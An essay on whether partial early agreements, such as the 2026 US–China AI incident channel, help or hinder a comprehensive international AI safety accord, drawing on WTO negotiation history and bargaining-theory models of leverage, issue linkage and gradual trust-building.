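# Do Partial Early Agreements Help or Block a Comprehensive International AI Safety Accord?

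## What a partial early agreement is, and what it would mean for it to help or block

At a summit in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of serious incidents involving artificial intelligence (AI) (Xinhua, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings*, 2026). Neither country has accepted a binding international limit on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Does the warning channel make such a limit more likely, less likely, or neither?

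The channel is an example of a partial early agreement, a deal that takes effect before the full accord some governments or campaigners want, and that settles fewer issues, binds fewer states or imposes weaker duties. Diplomats have long disagreed about whether such deals are useful. Some think a modest success builds the trust and habits a larger agreement depends on. Others think it uses up concessions and political pressure that the larger agreement will need.

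An agreement on AI safety is partial if it falls short of a comprehensive accord, which would have to bind every state that matters for frontier AI, cover the main risks (including AI-assisted cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, and the loss of human control over AI systems), and provide for verification and enforcement. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed the proposals made since 2023 and used them to outline a treaty. It would set a threshold for training compute, the amount of calculation used to produce a model, and require strict oversight of any development above it. Auditors would examine the models and the developers' information security and governance, and an international network of government AI safety institutes could order a pause if the risks were unacceptable. The proposals in the review put the lowest threshold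 between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ operations; the European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵ to identify models with "systemic risk". The accord would also need a procedure for revising the threshold, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. The audits would rely on tests of dangerous capabilities, which Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge cannot yet certify that a system is safe.

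### The vocabulary of trade negotiations

Most of the terms for discussing partial deals come from trade, especially from the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose 166 members negotiate common trade rules and oversee how they apply them. The members normally decide by consensus, according to the WTO's *Who we are* (2024). *On the Rocks* (Wolfe and Ungphakorn, 2025) defines consensus as no member present at the meeting objecting. This is a lower bar than unanimity, because a government can stay silent or stay away without blocking a decision, but any one member can still block it by objecting. On appointments to the WTO's appeals body, for example, the United States alone has opposed 130 members and has refused consensus more than eighty times.

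WTO rules permit voting in most cases, but members have voted only once, to admit Ecuador in 1995, and they soon came to regard that vote as a mistake. According to Wolfe and Ungphakorn, members are reluctant to vote because an outvoted government would not comply with a rule that its own legislature would never pass.

The most-favoured-nation rule, which the WTO (1996) traces to Article I of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, requires each member to treat the products of every other member at least as well as it treats those of any country. With some exceptions, a tariff cut that forty members negotiate among themselves therefore also applies to the other 126, which trade negotiators call free-riders because they give nothing in return.

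Members made their largest agreements in rounds, which were talks that lasted years and covered many subjects at once. A long agenda lets a government accept a loss on one subject in return for a gain on another. In the Uruguay Round of 1986–94, which created the WTO, governments accepted new rules on intellectual property in return for lower barriers to textiles, and agreed to protect geographical names of foods and drinks in return for reform of farm trade. The exchange could also run in a circle, with one country getting what it needed from a second, which got what it needed from a third.

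The single undertaking held these bargains together. Under this rule, in the WTO's words, "Nothing is agreed until everything is agreed." In its full sense, it also means that every member accepts the whole package. Without some such rule, a government that had secured access for its textiles could leave the talks before making concessions on patents in return. The drawback is that one unresolved subject holds up all the others. Wolfe and Ungphakorn list the difficulty of reaching consensus on a package among the reasons the Doha round, launched in 2001, failed after 2008.

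An early harvest is an exception to the single undertaking. Negotiators put the items they have settled into force and keep negotiating the rest. The WTO ministers who launched the Doha round allowed early agreements, provided that members took them into account when judging the balance of the final package. This condition was probably meant to stop members from benefiting from an early agreement and then bargaining as though they had received nothing.

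### Three ways of being partial

An early harvest is partial because it covers fewer issues. In 2022, for example, WTO ministers approved an agreement on fisheries subsidies and left further subsidy rules to a second phase of talks. Presidents Biden and Xi reached an AI deal of this type in Lima in late 2024, when they affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written ahead of the new US–China talks on AI safety, called it the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached.

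Other agreements include fewer states. About seventy WTO members have joined a 2021 agreement on how governments regulate services at home. Most of them wrote the new rules into their individual lists of commitments, which did not require the consent of the whole organisation. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation whose members do not include the United States or China, produced a framework convention on AI in 2024. It binds only the states that ratify it.

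An agreement can also include everyone but require little of them. Such agreements are not always easy to pass. At the WTO's 2024 ministerial conference in Abu Dhabi, India blocked a plan for two more years of farm talks because it wanted a decision on subsidies for public food stocks, even though the plan would have created no new rules or obligations. The United States and China had less trouble with the Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies, which both signed in 2026. Domino Theory's *Where the U.S. and China Stand on AI Safety* took the signatures as a sign of some common ground before the two governments' talks. Scholefield and colleagues note that many existing international AI governance initiatives also consist of voluntary commitments or broad principles.

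Being partial in one respect says little about the others, as the examples show when set side by side.

| Agreement | Issues | States | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| WTO fisheries subsidies (2022) | Part of one subject | Whole WTO membership, by consensus | Binding |
| WTO services regulation (2021) | One subject | About seventy members | Binding on participants |
| WTO farm-talks plan (2024, blocked) | Agriculture | Whole WTO membership | None beyond more talks |
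| Lima statement (2024) | Control of nuclear weapons use | Two | Political statement |
| Council of Europe convention (2024) | AI and human rights, democracy, the rule of law | Those that ratify | Binding on parties |
| Carolina Principles (2026) | Emerging technologies | Include the US and China | Principles |

The kind of gap determines what has to happen next. After the fisheries agreement, the same governments had to negotiate again on the subjects they had found too hard. The services agreement needs outsiders to join, and they may see no reason to if they already enjoy the benefits. Governments would have to turn the wording of the Carolina Principles, which they have already accepted, into obligations, and some may then discover that they had understood it differently. The US–China incident channel has all of these gaps. It has only two parties and covers only incidents, and Berkowitz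 (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear at the announcement which incidents would be grave enough for its use or what each side would have to tell the other. However, no comprehensive accord could work without these two parties.

### Helping and blocking as comparisons

Whether a first deal helps depends on what would have happened without it. Let *p*₁ be the probability that governments conclude a comprehensive accord by a given date if they take the first deal, and *p*₀ the probability if they turn it down. The deal helps if *p*₁ is greater than *p*₀ and blocks if it is smaller. The answer can depend on the date chosen. A deal that delays an accord by ten years but makes it more likely in the end blocks if the date is 2030 and helps if it is 2050. Because AI changes so fast, the earlier date may be the more important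 one.

So if states sign a small deal and a large one never follows, that is very little evidence of whether the small deal helped or blocked the large one. Suppose an accord has a 5% chance without the first deal and a 15% chance with it. The deal has tripled the chance, yet 85 times out of 100 an observer will see a small deal and no accord. Now suppose the chance is 40% without the first deal and 15% with it. The deal has done serious damage, but the observer will see the same outcome just as often. An observer can't distinguish the two cases from what happened after signature, because they differ only in *p*₀, the chance of an accord without the first deal, which nobody observes.

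A large deal that follows a small one does not prove that the small one helped, either, because governments do not sign small deals at random. They often settle for a small deal because a large one is out of reach, which makes the small deal look responsible when later attempts at a large one fail. They also tend to sign small deals when relations are good. Good relations produce large deals too, so the small deal gets credit for a success it may not have contributed to. The first bias makes small deals look harmful and the second makes them look helpful, but there is no reason to expect the two to cancel out.

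The WTO's fisheries talks are a real example. The second phase followed the 2022 agreement, and in December 2024 its chair reported that every member except India and Indonesia was ready to accept his text. One could argue that the 2022 deal had reduced the pressure to agree, and that two governments would have found it harder to hold up a single, larger agreement. But the objections concerned how much freedom developing countries with large fishing industries should keep, and they could have blocked the larger agreement too, leaving no 2022 deal either. Wolfe and Ungphakorn add that India wanted to renegotiate parts of the 2022 text, which its own minister had approved. This suggests that India also had difficulties with the part already agreed, which somewhat favors the view that a larger agreement would have failed too, though not conclusively.

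Evidence of how an early deal affected later talks is more useful than the order of events alone. If the early deal blocked a larger one, we should find that a government dropped a demand after signing or lost the means to press it, or that the public stopped asking for more. If it helped, later negotiators should have relied on something it produced, such as a working inspection procedure or officials' experience of dealing with each other. Comparison with similar talks that had no early deal can also help somewhat, although such talks are few and never quite alike.

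A deal's effect on the larger accord is separate from its own value. An incident channel that stops one false alarm from becoming a crisis might be worth having even if it made binding rules slightly less likely.

### Four outcomes

Four things may happen after a first deal. It may lead to a deeper agreement that would have been less likely without it. It may stall, meaning that a larger deal was possible, the first deal made it neither more nor less likely, and the follow-up lapsed for other reasons. It may displace a larger deal that governments would have had a better chance of reaching if they had held out. Or it may have been the only deal available, with *p*₀ and *p*₁ both close to zero.

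The short history of US–China talks on AI includes possible examples of most of these, and shows how hard they are to tell apart. The two governments held a first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to Asia Society, that channel did not continue after the US administration changed, which looks like a stall. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This agreement is wider than the 2024 Lima statement on nuclear weapons and on the same theme, so the Lima statement might seem to have led to it. But a different US president made the later agreement, after the Geneva channel had lapsed, and the two leaders might well have reached it without any precedent.

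A partial agreement can survive without leading to a comprehensive one. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, argue from earlier cases that Washington and Beijing can keep up a dialogue on shared risks if meetings are regular, the scope stays narrow and both sides see some value in it. That is good advice for avoiding a stall, but a dialogue that follows it may go on for decades without becoming anything larger, because a comprehensive accord requires the scope to widen.

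The hardest thing to judge is whether a partial agreement displaced a larger one or was the only deal available. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that at a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. If the American refusal is firm, the incident channel has displaced nothing so far, because no binding accord was available. Yet EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reports that nine days earlier Bessent had said the new dialogue would take up how to assess advanced models before deployment, which a comprehensive accord would also have to regulate. Public refusals are also bargaining positions, and they can change after an election or a bad enough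 accident. Even if the channel displaced nothing in 2026, when no larger deal was on offer, it could still block one in 2029 if governments then cited it as proof that they had already acted.

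## Leverage: how settling the easy issues first can sink the hard ones

An early agreement can block a larger one by using up negotiators' leverage, meaning what they can still grant or withhold to get what they want. If governments in the Uruguay Round had opened their textile markets in the first year, those that wanted patent rules would have had to offer something else in exchange.

The argument has three premises. Governments value issues differently, so one cares most about textiles and another about patents. Some governments would lose from an agreement on a hard issue and will accept it only in exchange for a concession on an easy one. Once governments have settled an issue, they cannot trade it again. If all three premises are true, settling the easy issues early can leave governments with nothing to offer in exchange for agreement on a hard one.

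### An example with two issues

Suppose governments A and B are negotiating over issues X and Y. In a common unit of value, A gains 6 and B gains 1 from a deal on X, while A loses 3 and B gains 8 from a deal on Y. X is the easy issue because both gain from it, and Y is hard because A loses. Both would sign a package of the two deals, since A would gain 3 overall and B would gain 9.

If A and B settle X alone, they gain 7 between them. B then has nothing left to offer A in return for Y, which would leave A 3 worse off, so A refuses. They miss the further 5 that Y would have added to their combined gain.

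B could instead refuse to settle X until A accepts Y as well, but the package may fail. Let *p* be the chance that it succeeds if they hold out for it, and assume for now that failure leaves both with nothing. (This is the *p*₀ of the previous section; settling X alone reduces *p*₁ to zero.) Holding out is worth 12*p* in total on average, while settling X alone is worth 7. So even when settling X early is certain to prevent agreement on Y, it is the better choice in total unless *p* exceeds 7/12, or about 58%.

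Each government, however, chooses by its own payoff rather than the total. A gets 6 from the early deal and at most 3 from the package, so it wants the early deal whatever *p* is. B gets 1 from the early deal and 9*p* from waiting, so it holds out whenever *p* is above 1/9. If *p* is between 1/9 and 7/12, B blocks the early deal even though waiting lowers the expected total. A government that refuses an early harvest may therefore be right about its own interests and still leave the two countries worse off overall.

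If X can be divided, they can also settle one third of it now and hold back the rest. A gets 2 immediately. The remaining two thirds are worth 4 to A, more than the 3 it would lose on Y, so A still gains 1 by completing the package.

| Course | A | B | Total | Total if *p* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settle all of X now | 6 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Wait for the package | 3*p* | 9*p* | 12*p* | 6 |
| Settle a third of X now, hold back the rest | 2 + *p* | ⅓ + 8⅔*p* | 2⅓ + 9⅔*p* | about 7.2 |

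The instalment beats pure waiting for any *p* below 1, because A and B keep a third of X if the talks fail and lose nothing if the talks succeed. It beats the full early deal when *p* exceeds 14/29, about 48%. Both governments prefer it to waiting, so they can agree on it even when B would refuse to settle all of X early.

They could settle more than a third of X. A will accept Y as long as the remainder of X is worth more than 3 to it, so they can settle anything short of half, and near that limit the break-even chance falls to about 41%. But settling that much leaves no room for error about how much A loses from Y. If A turns out to lose 3.5, the remaining half of X is too little to make up for it, while two thirds would still be enough. Governments can cut a tariff in stages, but some issues cannot be divided, such as whether to admit a country to an organisation.

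Waiting is less attractive when late gains are worth less. If they lose 10% of their value each year, a package that is certain to succeed in six years is worth only 6.4 today, less than X alone. With a three-year wait, *p* has to exceed 80% for waiting to beat the full early deal. For the instalment, the threshold is 66%, because a third of X arrives at once.

Side payments change the result more. Suppose A and B have settled X, and B then pays A to accept Y. Any payment between 3 and 8 leaves both better off, so they can still settle the hard issue and reach the full 12. The payment need not be money. If A were China and B the United States, B might relax its controls on chip exports. B still has a reason to resist the early deal. If the two split the gain from Y equally, B pays 5.5 and finishes with 3.5 overall, when the package would have given it 9.

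The assumption that failure leaves nothing also matters. If A and B could still settle X after the package failed, holding out would only delay agreement on X. But B's threat to withhold X would then be weak, because A knows that B gains 1 from X and can refuse Y until B agrees to settle X alone. A single undertaking strengthens B's position by preventing it from settling X separately, even if it is tempted to.

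### How far the premises hold

The instalment has a close counterpart in bargaining theory. Acharya and Ortner (2013), in *Delays and Partial Agreements in Multi-Issue Bargaining*, model two players who divide two pies. Pie X is available from the start. Pie Y arrives later, with the same probability in every period until it does. Player 1 values all of X at 1 and all of Y at *r*, a number between 0 and 1, while player 2 values all of X at *r* and all of Y at 1. In each period one player is chosen at random to make an offer, and both players discount the next period's gains by a factor δ. They cannot commit to a division of Y before it arrives.

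If they have finished X by then, they split Y about evenly, because neither has anything else to offer. This is wasteful, since player 2 values Y more. If some of X remains, player 1 takes it and gives up most of Y in return. Acharya and Ortner prove that the players hold back part of X when the probability that Y arrives in the next period is greater than

(1 − δ)/δ × 2*r*²/(1 − *r*²),

and that the fraction they hold back is *r*δ/(2 − δ). For δ = 0.95 and *r* = 0.5, they hold back 45% of X as long as Y has at least a 3.5% chance of arriving each period. Player 1's average share of Y then falls from a half to about 5%. For less patient players with more similar tastes (δ = 0.8 and *r* = 0.8), the chance has to be above 89%, so in most cases they settle all of X at once. The players also hold back more of X the larger Y is, and if Y is large enough they postpone X altogether.

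These results support the premise about different values. Acharya and Ortner (2012) note in an earlier version of the paper that players who value both pies alike settle each one as soon as they can. The model gives less support to the idea that early settlement sinks the hard issue. Each player gains from any slice of Y, so they always reach agreement on it, and the only harm is that they divide it badly. Early settlement can prevent any agreement on Y only if some party is worse off with Y than without it, as A is in the example. A binding limit on frontier AI is that kind of issue if some government whose consent it needs would rather have no limit at all. A government that wants a limit but disagrees about the details is more like the players in Acharya and Ortner's model.

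The harm in their model also depends on the players being unable to make binding promises. If they could commit to a division of Y, they would bargain over both pies at the start and have no reason to hold anything back. The earlier version illustrates this with an economics department that has two posts to fill. The political economists have found a candidate and need the theorists' votes. They offer to support the theorists' choice for the other post in return, but nothing binds them to do so once their own candidate has the job. The theorists may therefore delay their votes until they have found a candidate too.

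Some experimental evidence supports the premise that negotiators need easy issues to trade for concessions on hard ones. *Beyond Dividing the Pie* (Bochet, Khanna and Siegenthaler, 2023) had participants bargain over both prices and which issues to include, and found that beneficial agreements depended critically on the freedom to make deals on bundles of issues. But people do not always want that freedom. In another experiment, *The Choice of the Agenda in Labor Negotiations* (2005), participants could negotiate wages and employment together or negotiate a single issue. Most chose the single issue, although it produced less in total, and showed a preference for keeping authority over decisions. Governments may likewise refuse to negotiate a subject because they want to control it themselves. In that case, an early deal on something else wastes no leverage, because no package would have included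 that subject.

The weakest premise is that governments cannot bargain with an issue again once it is settled. Busch and Horstmann (1999), in *The Game of Negotiations*, assume this by making accepted offers final in their model. They note that reopening a settled issue counts as bad faith in collective bargaining, and their results suggest that both sides can gain by ruling out such reopening. Governments are less strict, and a deal they have agreed but not yet put into force still gives them leverage. In 2014, India blocked the WTO's trade facilitation agreement, which ministers had already approved, to press its demands on food stocks.

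Even after a deal is in force, a party can threaten to suspend its side of it, and the threat is stronger when the benefits arrive over time. A government can raise a tariff again next year, but it cannot take back technical knowledge once the other side has learned it. An early deal that yields benefits each year and can be suspended by either side therefore uses up much less leverage than a one-time transfer. An AI incident channel is a deal of this kind, but suspending it probably would not put much pressure on anyone, because the government that suspended it would lose the warnings too.

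### What governments do while they wait

Climate negotiations suggest that circumstances change while parties wait to negotiate, which the two-issue example does not account for. In *Regional Initiatives and the Cost of Delaying Binding Climate Change Agreements*, Beccherle and Tirole (2010) study two regions that set their own policies now and expect to negotiate a binding limit on emissions later. In one illustration, each region decides how much polluting equipment to replace with clean equipment before the talks begin.

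A region that replaces little will find deep emissions cuts expensive later. If the talks failed, it would therefore emit a lot and harm its neighbor. The neighbor will concede more to keep the talks from failing, so the region gains by having done little. Beccherle and Tirole call this the brinkmanship effect, and it is strongest for regions with a lot of bargaining power.

Weak regions also invest too little in clean equipment, but for a different reason. A weak region captures hardly any of the gain from an agreement, so its outcome depends mainly on how well it would do if the talks failed. Without an agreement it would emit more, and clean equipment would be less useful to it. When damage rises faster than emissions, committing to high emissions also makes each extra ton more harmful to everyone, which pushes other regions to emit less.

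As a result, emissions after the eventual treaty are always higher than if governments had agreed at the start. In some versions of the model, they are higher than if governments had never planned to negotiate. In the clean-equipment illustration, however, regions invest as much before a delayed negotiation as they would if none were planned, and the late treaty cuts emissions, so it is better than no treaty.

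The model implies that waiting can reduce the value of A and B's package. Suppose that, while waiting, A changes its position so that it would lose 5 instead of 3 by accepting Y. The package is then worth 10, and *p* must exceed 70% for waiting to beat the early deal. A government that expected a limit on training compute could do something similar by building more data centers first, so that it would lose more from the limit and others would have to offer more for its consent.

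Beccherle and Tirole recommend a narrow early deal to address this problem. If an ambitious climate treaty is impossible today, they write, governments should at least limit how many emission permits they sell in advance and how many current permits companies may save for later use. Both practices put rights to future emissions into private hands, which makes later cuts harder. An early deal of this type gives away none of the benefits that could be traded for concessions on a harder issue. It only stops the parties from improving their bargaining positions at each other's expense, so the leverage argument is not a reason to refuse it.

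### What it costs to tie issues together

Defenders of leverage often conclude that governments should refuse separate deals and insist on a package. The economics of issue linkage (making agreement on one issue depend on agreement on another) gives this mixed support. In *Issue linkage and issue tie-in in multilateral negotiations*, Conconi and Perroni (2002) distinguish the freedom to trade concessions across issues from a tie-in, a rule that forbids single-issue agreements. They argue that countries need this freedom, but that a rule forcing them to link issues may or may not help.

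In the model, three identical countries trade with one another and suffer from one another's pollution. Where trade is important, a tie-in between the environmental and trade agreements can hold a global agreement together. In one set of results, full cooperation gives each country a payoff of 0.722. Without a tie-in, a country can leave the environmental agreement, stay in the trade agreement and get 0.742. The other two fall to 0.697, but they accept this because any response would leave them even worse off. With a tie-in, the country would have to leave the trade agreement as well and would get 0.642, so it stays in both.

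Where trade matters little, a tie-in can do the opposite. Full cooperation now gives each country a payoff of 0.907, but a country that leaves both agreements gets 0.923, because it avoids the cost of cutting pollution and loses little trade. Without a tie-in, the other two would respond by dropping their environmental agreement and keeping their trade agreement. This would raise their own payoffs from 0.866 to 0.868 and lower the deserter's to 0.859, which is enough to deter it from leaving. Under a tie-in, they cannot keep only the trade agreement. Dropping both agreements would give them just 0.863, so they go on cooperating and the deserter keeps its 0.923.

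Conconi and Perroni tried 190 combinations of the model's settings. The tie-in made a difference in 37% of them, and in nine tenths of those it made the global agreement stable. The combinations are points on a grid, so the results don't show how often real negotiations resemble each one. Some results also change if countries can make side payments. They conclude that tie-ins are more likely to help with small environmental problems and to get in the way of solving large ones such as climate change. If the same holds for AI, trade concessions could help secure a modest safety rule but would be a poor way to sustain a costly limit on frontier development. The model doesn't include early deals, so it can inform the choice of whether to require a package but doesn't show what happens when governments settle one part first.

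Tying issues together also creates more opportunities to say no. Suppose A and B are certain to agree on trading X for Y, but the trade can't take effect until negotiators settle six unrelated subjects, each with an independent 90% chance of success. The chance of settling all six is 0.9⁶, or 53%, which is below the 58% needed to justify waiting. A large membership has the same effect. If each of the WTO's 166 members had a 1% chance of objecting to a text, independently of the others, the text would pass only 19% of the time. Real objections are not independent. A new subject can also create trades as well as disputes, so adding a subject improves the odds only if the new trades help more than the new disputes hurt.

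Large packages may also distort judgment. Canidio and Karle (2021), in *The Focusing Effect in Negotiations*, assume that people pay too much attention to whatever varies most between their options. When the other issues are important enough, both sides focus heavily on the payment that balances the deal, but to different degrees. They may then leave out an issue they should have included or fail to agree at all. Parties who foresee this may sign an incomplete agreement first.

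A package can also force through something harmful. If Y instead made A worse off by 5 and B better off by only 3, it would be a net loss of 2. With X attached, A would still gain 1 and B would gain 4, so both would sign, even though their combined gain would be 5 and X alone would have given them 7. B would hold out for this package just as it did for the better one. From the outside, a government using its leverage to secure something valuable looks the same as one holding an agreement hostage for something that isn't, because both withhold consent to X until they get Y. Observers tend to choose between the two descriptions based on what they think of Y.

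The order of negotiation matters even in a package where nothing takes effect early. Fershtman (1990), in *The importance of the agenda in bargaining*, models players who settle issues one at a time but put nothing into force until they have settled them all, much as in a single undertaking. In this model, the order affects who gets what, and the outcome can be inefficient if the players disagree about which issues matter most. The players therefore have reason to fight over the agenda before they discuss any substance.

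Some work on agendas favors starting with easy issues. Flamini, in *First Things First?*, finds that two parties who value the issues similarly both prefer to begin with the most important one. But if a rejected offer on some issue could end the talks, both prefer to postpone that issue, however important it is, to avoid putting the rest at risk. Talks may also never begin without an easy start. The Program on Negotiation's *International Negotiations and Agenda Setting* describes four experiments by Nour Kteily and colleagues in which participants in a powerful role were more willing to negotiate when the weaker side proposed starting with minor issues. Participants in the weaker role did not share this preference. Their reluctance makes sense if they feared losing their leverage, but if a weak party insists on starting with the hard issues, the stronger side may refuse to negotiate.

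One side can also learn about the other from an easy deal. In Busch and Horstmann's model, a buyer and a seller negotiate the prices of two goods. Both know what the easy good is worth to the buyer, but only the buyer knows what the hard one is worth. If the buyer values the hard good little but the seller suspects otherwise, the buyer can start by conceding a high price for the easy good. A buyer who valued the hard good highly would lose too much from the same concession and the delay that comes with it, so the seller believes the signal and asks less for the hard good. When such signals are needed, both sides prefer each deal to take effect as soon as they reach it, because the buyer then loses less by signaling. However, both sides gain from trading each good, so neither side in this model has A's reason to walk away after the first deal.

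A first step that changes what the parties believe can also change their chance of finishing. If A and B have a 60% chance of concluding the package by waiting, settling a third of X now is still better in total as long as their chance of completing the rest stays above 50%. If waiting offers an 80% chance, the chance after that step must stay above 75%. Settling all of X now has to change beliefs far more to make up for the leverage it uses. If waiting offers an 80% chance, settling all of X matches it only if there is a 52% chance that A will later accept Y without payment.

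## Momentum: how a first deal changes trust between governments and support at home

An early agreement creates momentum when it makes a later, deeper agreement more likely. It may do this by showing governments that the other side keeps its promises, and by creating groups at home that want further agreements. These two effects do not always occur together, because officials can come to trust their foreign counterparts while voters at home decide that someone has dealt with the problem.

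### Testing a partner with small stakes

*Starting small and renegotiation* (Watson, 1999) models a partnership in which each side knows its own intentions but not the other's. The partners jointly set the stakes over time, and each decides separately whether to cooperate or betray. In the model, they start with low stakes and raise them as they learn about each other.

A two-stage example, much simpler than Watson's model, shows why. Suppose two governments are considering a mutual limit on a dangerous activity. At full stakes, each gains 1 a year while both comply. If only one complies, it loses 3 and the cheater gains 2. If both cheat, neither gains anything, and any cheating ends the agreement.

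A patient government values next year's gains at 90% of this year's. Lasting cooperation is worth 10 to it, so it doesn't want to cheat a partner that complies. An impatient government, perhaps one that expects to lose office, values next year's gains at only 40%. Lasting cooperation is worth about 1.7 to it, so it would rather cheat and gain 2. Neither government knows whether the other is patient, and each puts the chance at 20%.

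If the two governments start at full stakes, a patient government that complies has a 20% chance of gaining 10 and an 80% chance of losing 3. On average it loses 0.4, so it stays out. If the first year's stakes are instead a tenth of the full level, and rise to full if both comply, the patient government risks 0.3 in the first year and gains 1.58 on average, so it joins.

The impatient government can either cheat in the first year, for an average gain of 0.04, or comply for a year to cheat at full stakes later. Waiting exposes it to the risk that its partner cheats first, and on average it would lose 0.06. It therefore cheats at once, while cheating does little harm. If the first year passes without cheating, each patient government knows that it has a patient partner.

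A first step can be too large or too small. If first-year stakes are above about 69% of the full level, even a patient government would rather cheat than comply, because it expects its partner to cheat. If they are below about 6%, even an impatient government will comply for a year, because it has so little to gain by cheating. A step that small is safe, but both kinds of government take it, so a partner can't use it to tell them apart.

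The first step can be made small enough to work even when trust is very low. If each side puts the chance that the other is patient at 2%, first-year stakes between about 0.5% and 6% of the full level still work. A later paper, *Starting Small and Commitment*, finds the same in a more general model: trustworthy partners can cooperate however pessimistic they are at first. In the model's most efficient equilibria, partners' behavior quickly shows whether they are trustworthy, which the paper contrasts with the outcome when partners can renegotiate. In the two-stage example, too, cheaters would have more reason to delay cheating if behaving well briefly could persuade the other side to raise the stakes early.

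Arms control is the most natural application. According to a project summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, countries rarely agree to huge arms reductions quickly, because a country that followed through while the other cheated would face disaster. They usually proceed in phases, starting with a small set of issues. Andreoni and Samuelson (2006) likewise describe small initial stakes as a way for parties to show willingness to cooperate, and to assess it in others, with little at stake.

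All of this assumes that each side can see what the other does. If monitors would catch only half of all first-year cheating, a year without a reported violation raises the estimated chance of a patient partner from 20% to just 33%. If they would catch only one cheater in ten, the estimate barely rises, to 22%.

A first deal can help by creating ways to detect violations. To run even a small agreement, governments have to define what they are counting, name officials who will receive reports and settle what inspectors may see. Negotiators can reuse these arrangements if the stakes rise later. This kind of momentum does not depend on governments proving their good faith, and it may be more dependable than momentum based on trust when the first commitment is so easy to keep that no one is tempted to cheat.

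### Steps that governments cannot reverse

In Watson's model, a betrayed partner can end the relationship, but governments sometimes take steps that they can't undo, such as destroying weapons that would be hard to rebuild. Lockwood and Thomas (2002), in *Gradualism and Irreversibility*, study how much cooperation two players can reach through such steps. Each player chooses a level of cooperation in every period and can raise it later but never lower it. A higher level leaves the player who chooses it worse off and the other better off.

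When steps are irreversible, cooperation has to rise gradually, with each step giving the other side a reason to take its next one. The only threat a player can make is to go no further. A jump straight to full cooperation would leave nothing to withhold, so each player would prefer to let the other jump alone. If players could lower their levels of cooperation, each could threaten to stop cooperating whenever the other cheated, and sufficiently patient players could then move to full cooperation immediately.

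In one of Lockwood and Thomas's examples, a player's payoff in each period is the other player's level minus half the square of its own. Full cooperation is a level of 1, which gives each player 0.5. If both discount the next period by a factor of 0.8, the best they can do is to start at 0.4 and then follow the rule

next level = 0.4 + (current level)² / 1.6.

This takes them to 0.5, 0.56, 0.59 and 0.62, approaching but never reaching 0.8. They stop short of 1 because each further step requires a larger sacrifice per unit. At level *c*, a side that raises its own level slightly gives up *c* per unit. In return, the other side takes its next step, which is worth 1 per unit but comes a period late and so counts for only 0.8. Above a level of 0.8, a side would give up more than it gains.

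Lockwood and Thomas prove that when payoffs change smoothly, cooperation stops below the full level, however patient the players are. But the loss can be small. At a level of 0.8, each player gets 0.48 per period, 96% of what full cooperation would give, because the last few steps add little. The limit approaches full cooperation as players become more patient.

The result differs if each unit of cooperation lowers a player's own payoff by one fixed amount and raises the other player's by another, all the way up to full cooperation. Suppose those amounts are 0.6 and 1. With a discount factor of 0.8, the players close a quarter of the remaining gap in every period, reaching 25%, 44% and then 58% of full cooperation and approaching 100% over time. With a discount factor of 0.6 or less, they never start cooperating.

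Gradual steps work worst when most of the benefit arrives at the end. Lockwood and Thomas give an example in which each player's payoff jumps by 1 when the other completes the last step. Full cooperation would give each player 1.5 per period. But nothing follows the last step, so neither player has a reason to take it, and even very patient players average only about 0.5. An AI accord may resemble this example if a limit on frontier training gives little protection until every major developer accepts it. Most of the benefit would then depend on the final step, and small irreversible steps would not secure it.

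However, a government can easily lift a limit on training. This makes the limit fragile, but it also lets each side punish cheating, which the players in this model cannot do. The model's gradual, irreversible steps better describe commitments such as dismantling facilities or sharing technical knowledge.

Tariff cuts are reversible too, yet governments usually make them gradually. Lockwood and Thomas summarize other economists' explanations, in which a first round of cuts changes the economy in ways that make further cuts easier to sustain. In one, workers leave a protected industry and some lose the skills that made them productive there, so their country has less to gain from restoring protection. Chisik (1998) reaches a similar conclusion about firms that specialize and invest to serve a foreign market. Because they cannot recover these investments, a breakdown in trade would do more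 harm each year, and the lowest tariff the two countries can sustain keeps falling. In these models, momentum comes from how workers and firms in each country respond to the deal.

### Who pushes for the next deal

The best-known argument that trade deals spread in this way is Richard Baldwin's *A Domino Theory of Regionalism* (1993). Baldwin argues that when members of a trading bloc integrate more closely, exporters in countries outside it lose sales to competitors inside, so they lobby their own governments harder to join. Some of those governments join, and the larger bloc then hurts exporters in the remaining outside countries in more markets, so they lobby even harder.

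For example, suppose that a bloc has five members and that exclusion costs an outsider's exporters 1 unit of profit per member. Four outsiders will join when this cost exceeds 5.5, 6.5, 7.5 and 12 respectively, with higher thresholds where domestic opposition is stronger. At first the cost is 5 and nobody joins. Closer integration then raises the cost to 1.2 per member, or 6 in total, and the first outsider joins. With six members the cost is 7.2, so the second joins, and with seven it is 8.4, so the third does. With eight members the cost is 9.6, and the fourth outsider stays out. A small change inside the bloc has brought in three countries without changing their views on free trade.

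Evidence from trade agreements supports the basic mechanism. In *Are Free Trade Agreements Contagious?*, Baldwin and Jaimovich (2010) built an index of how much pressure each agreement should put on countries outside it, and tested it alongside political, economic and geographical explanations. They found that agreements do spread through this pressure, and the result held across various statistical methods and samples.

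The domino argument assumes that countries lose something by staying out of an agreement. A tariff cut under the most-favoured-nation rule puts no pressure on outsiders to join, because they get it anyway. An AI safety agreement could have the same problem, or a worse one, since a country that stays out may gain an advantage over rivals that have accepted limits. Membership would have to bring something that outsiders want, such as access to advanced chips or to members' markets. Even then, the argument is about how an agreement gains members and gives no reason to expect existing members to accept stricter duties.

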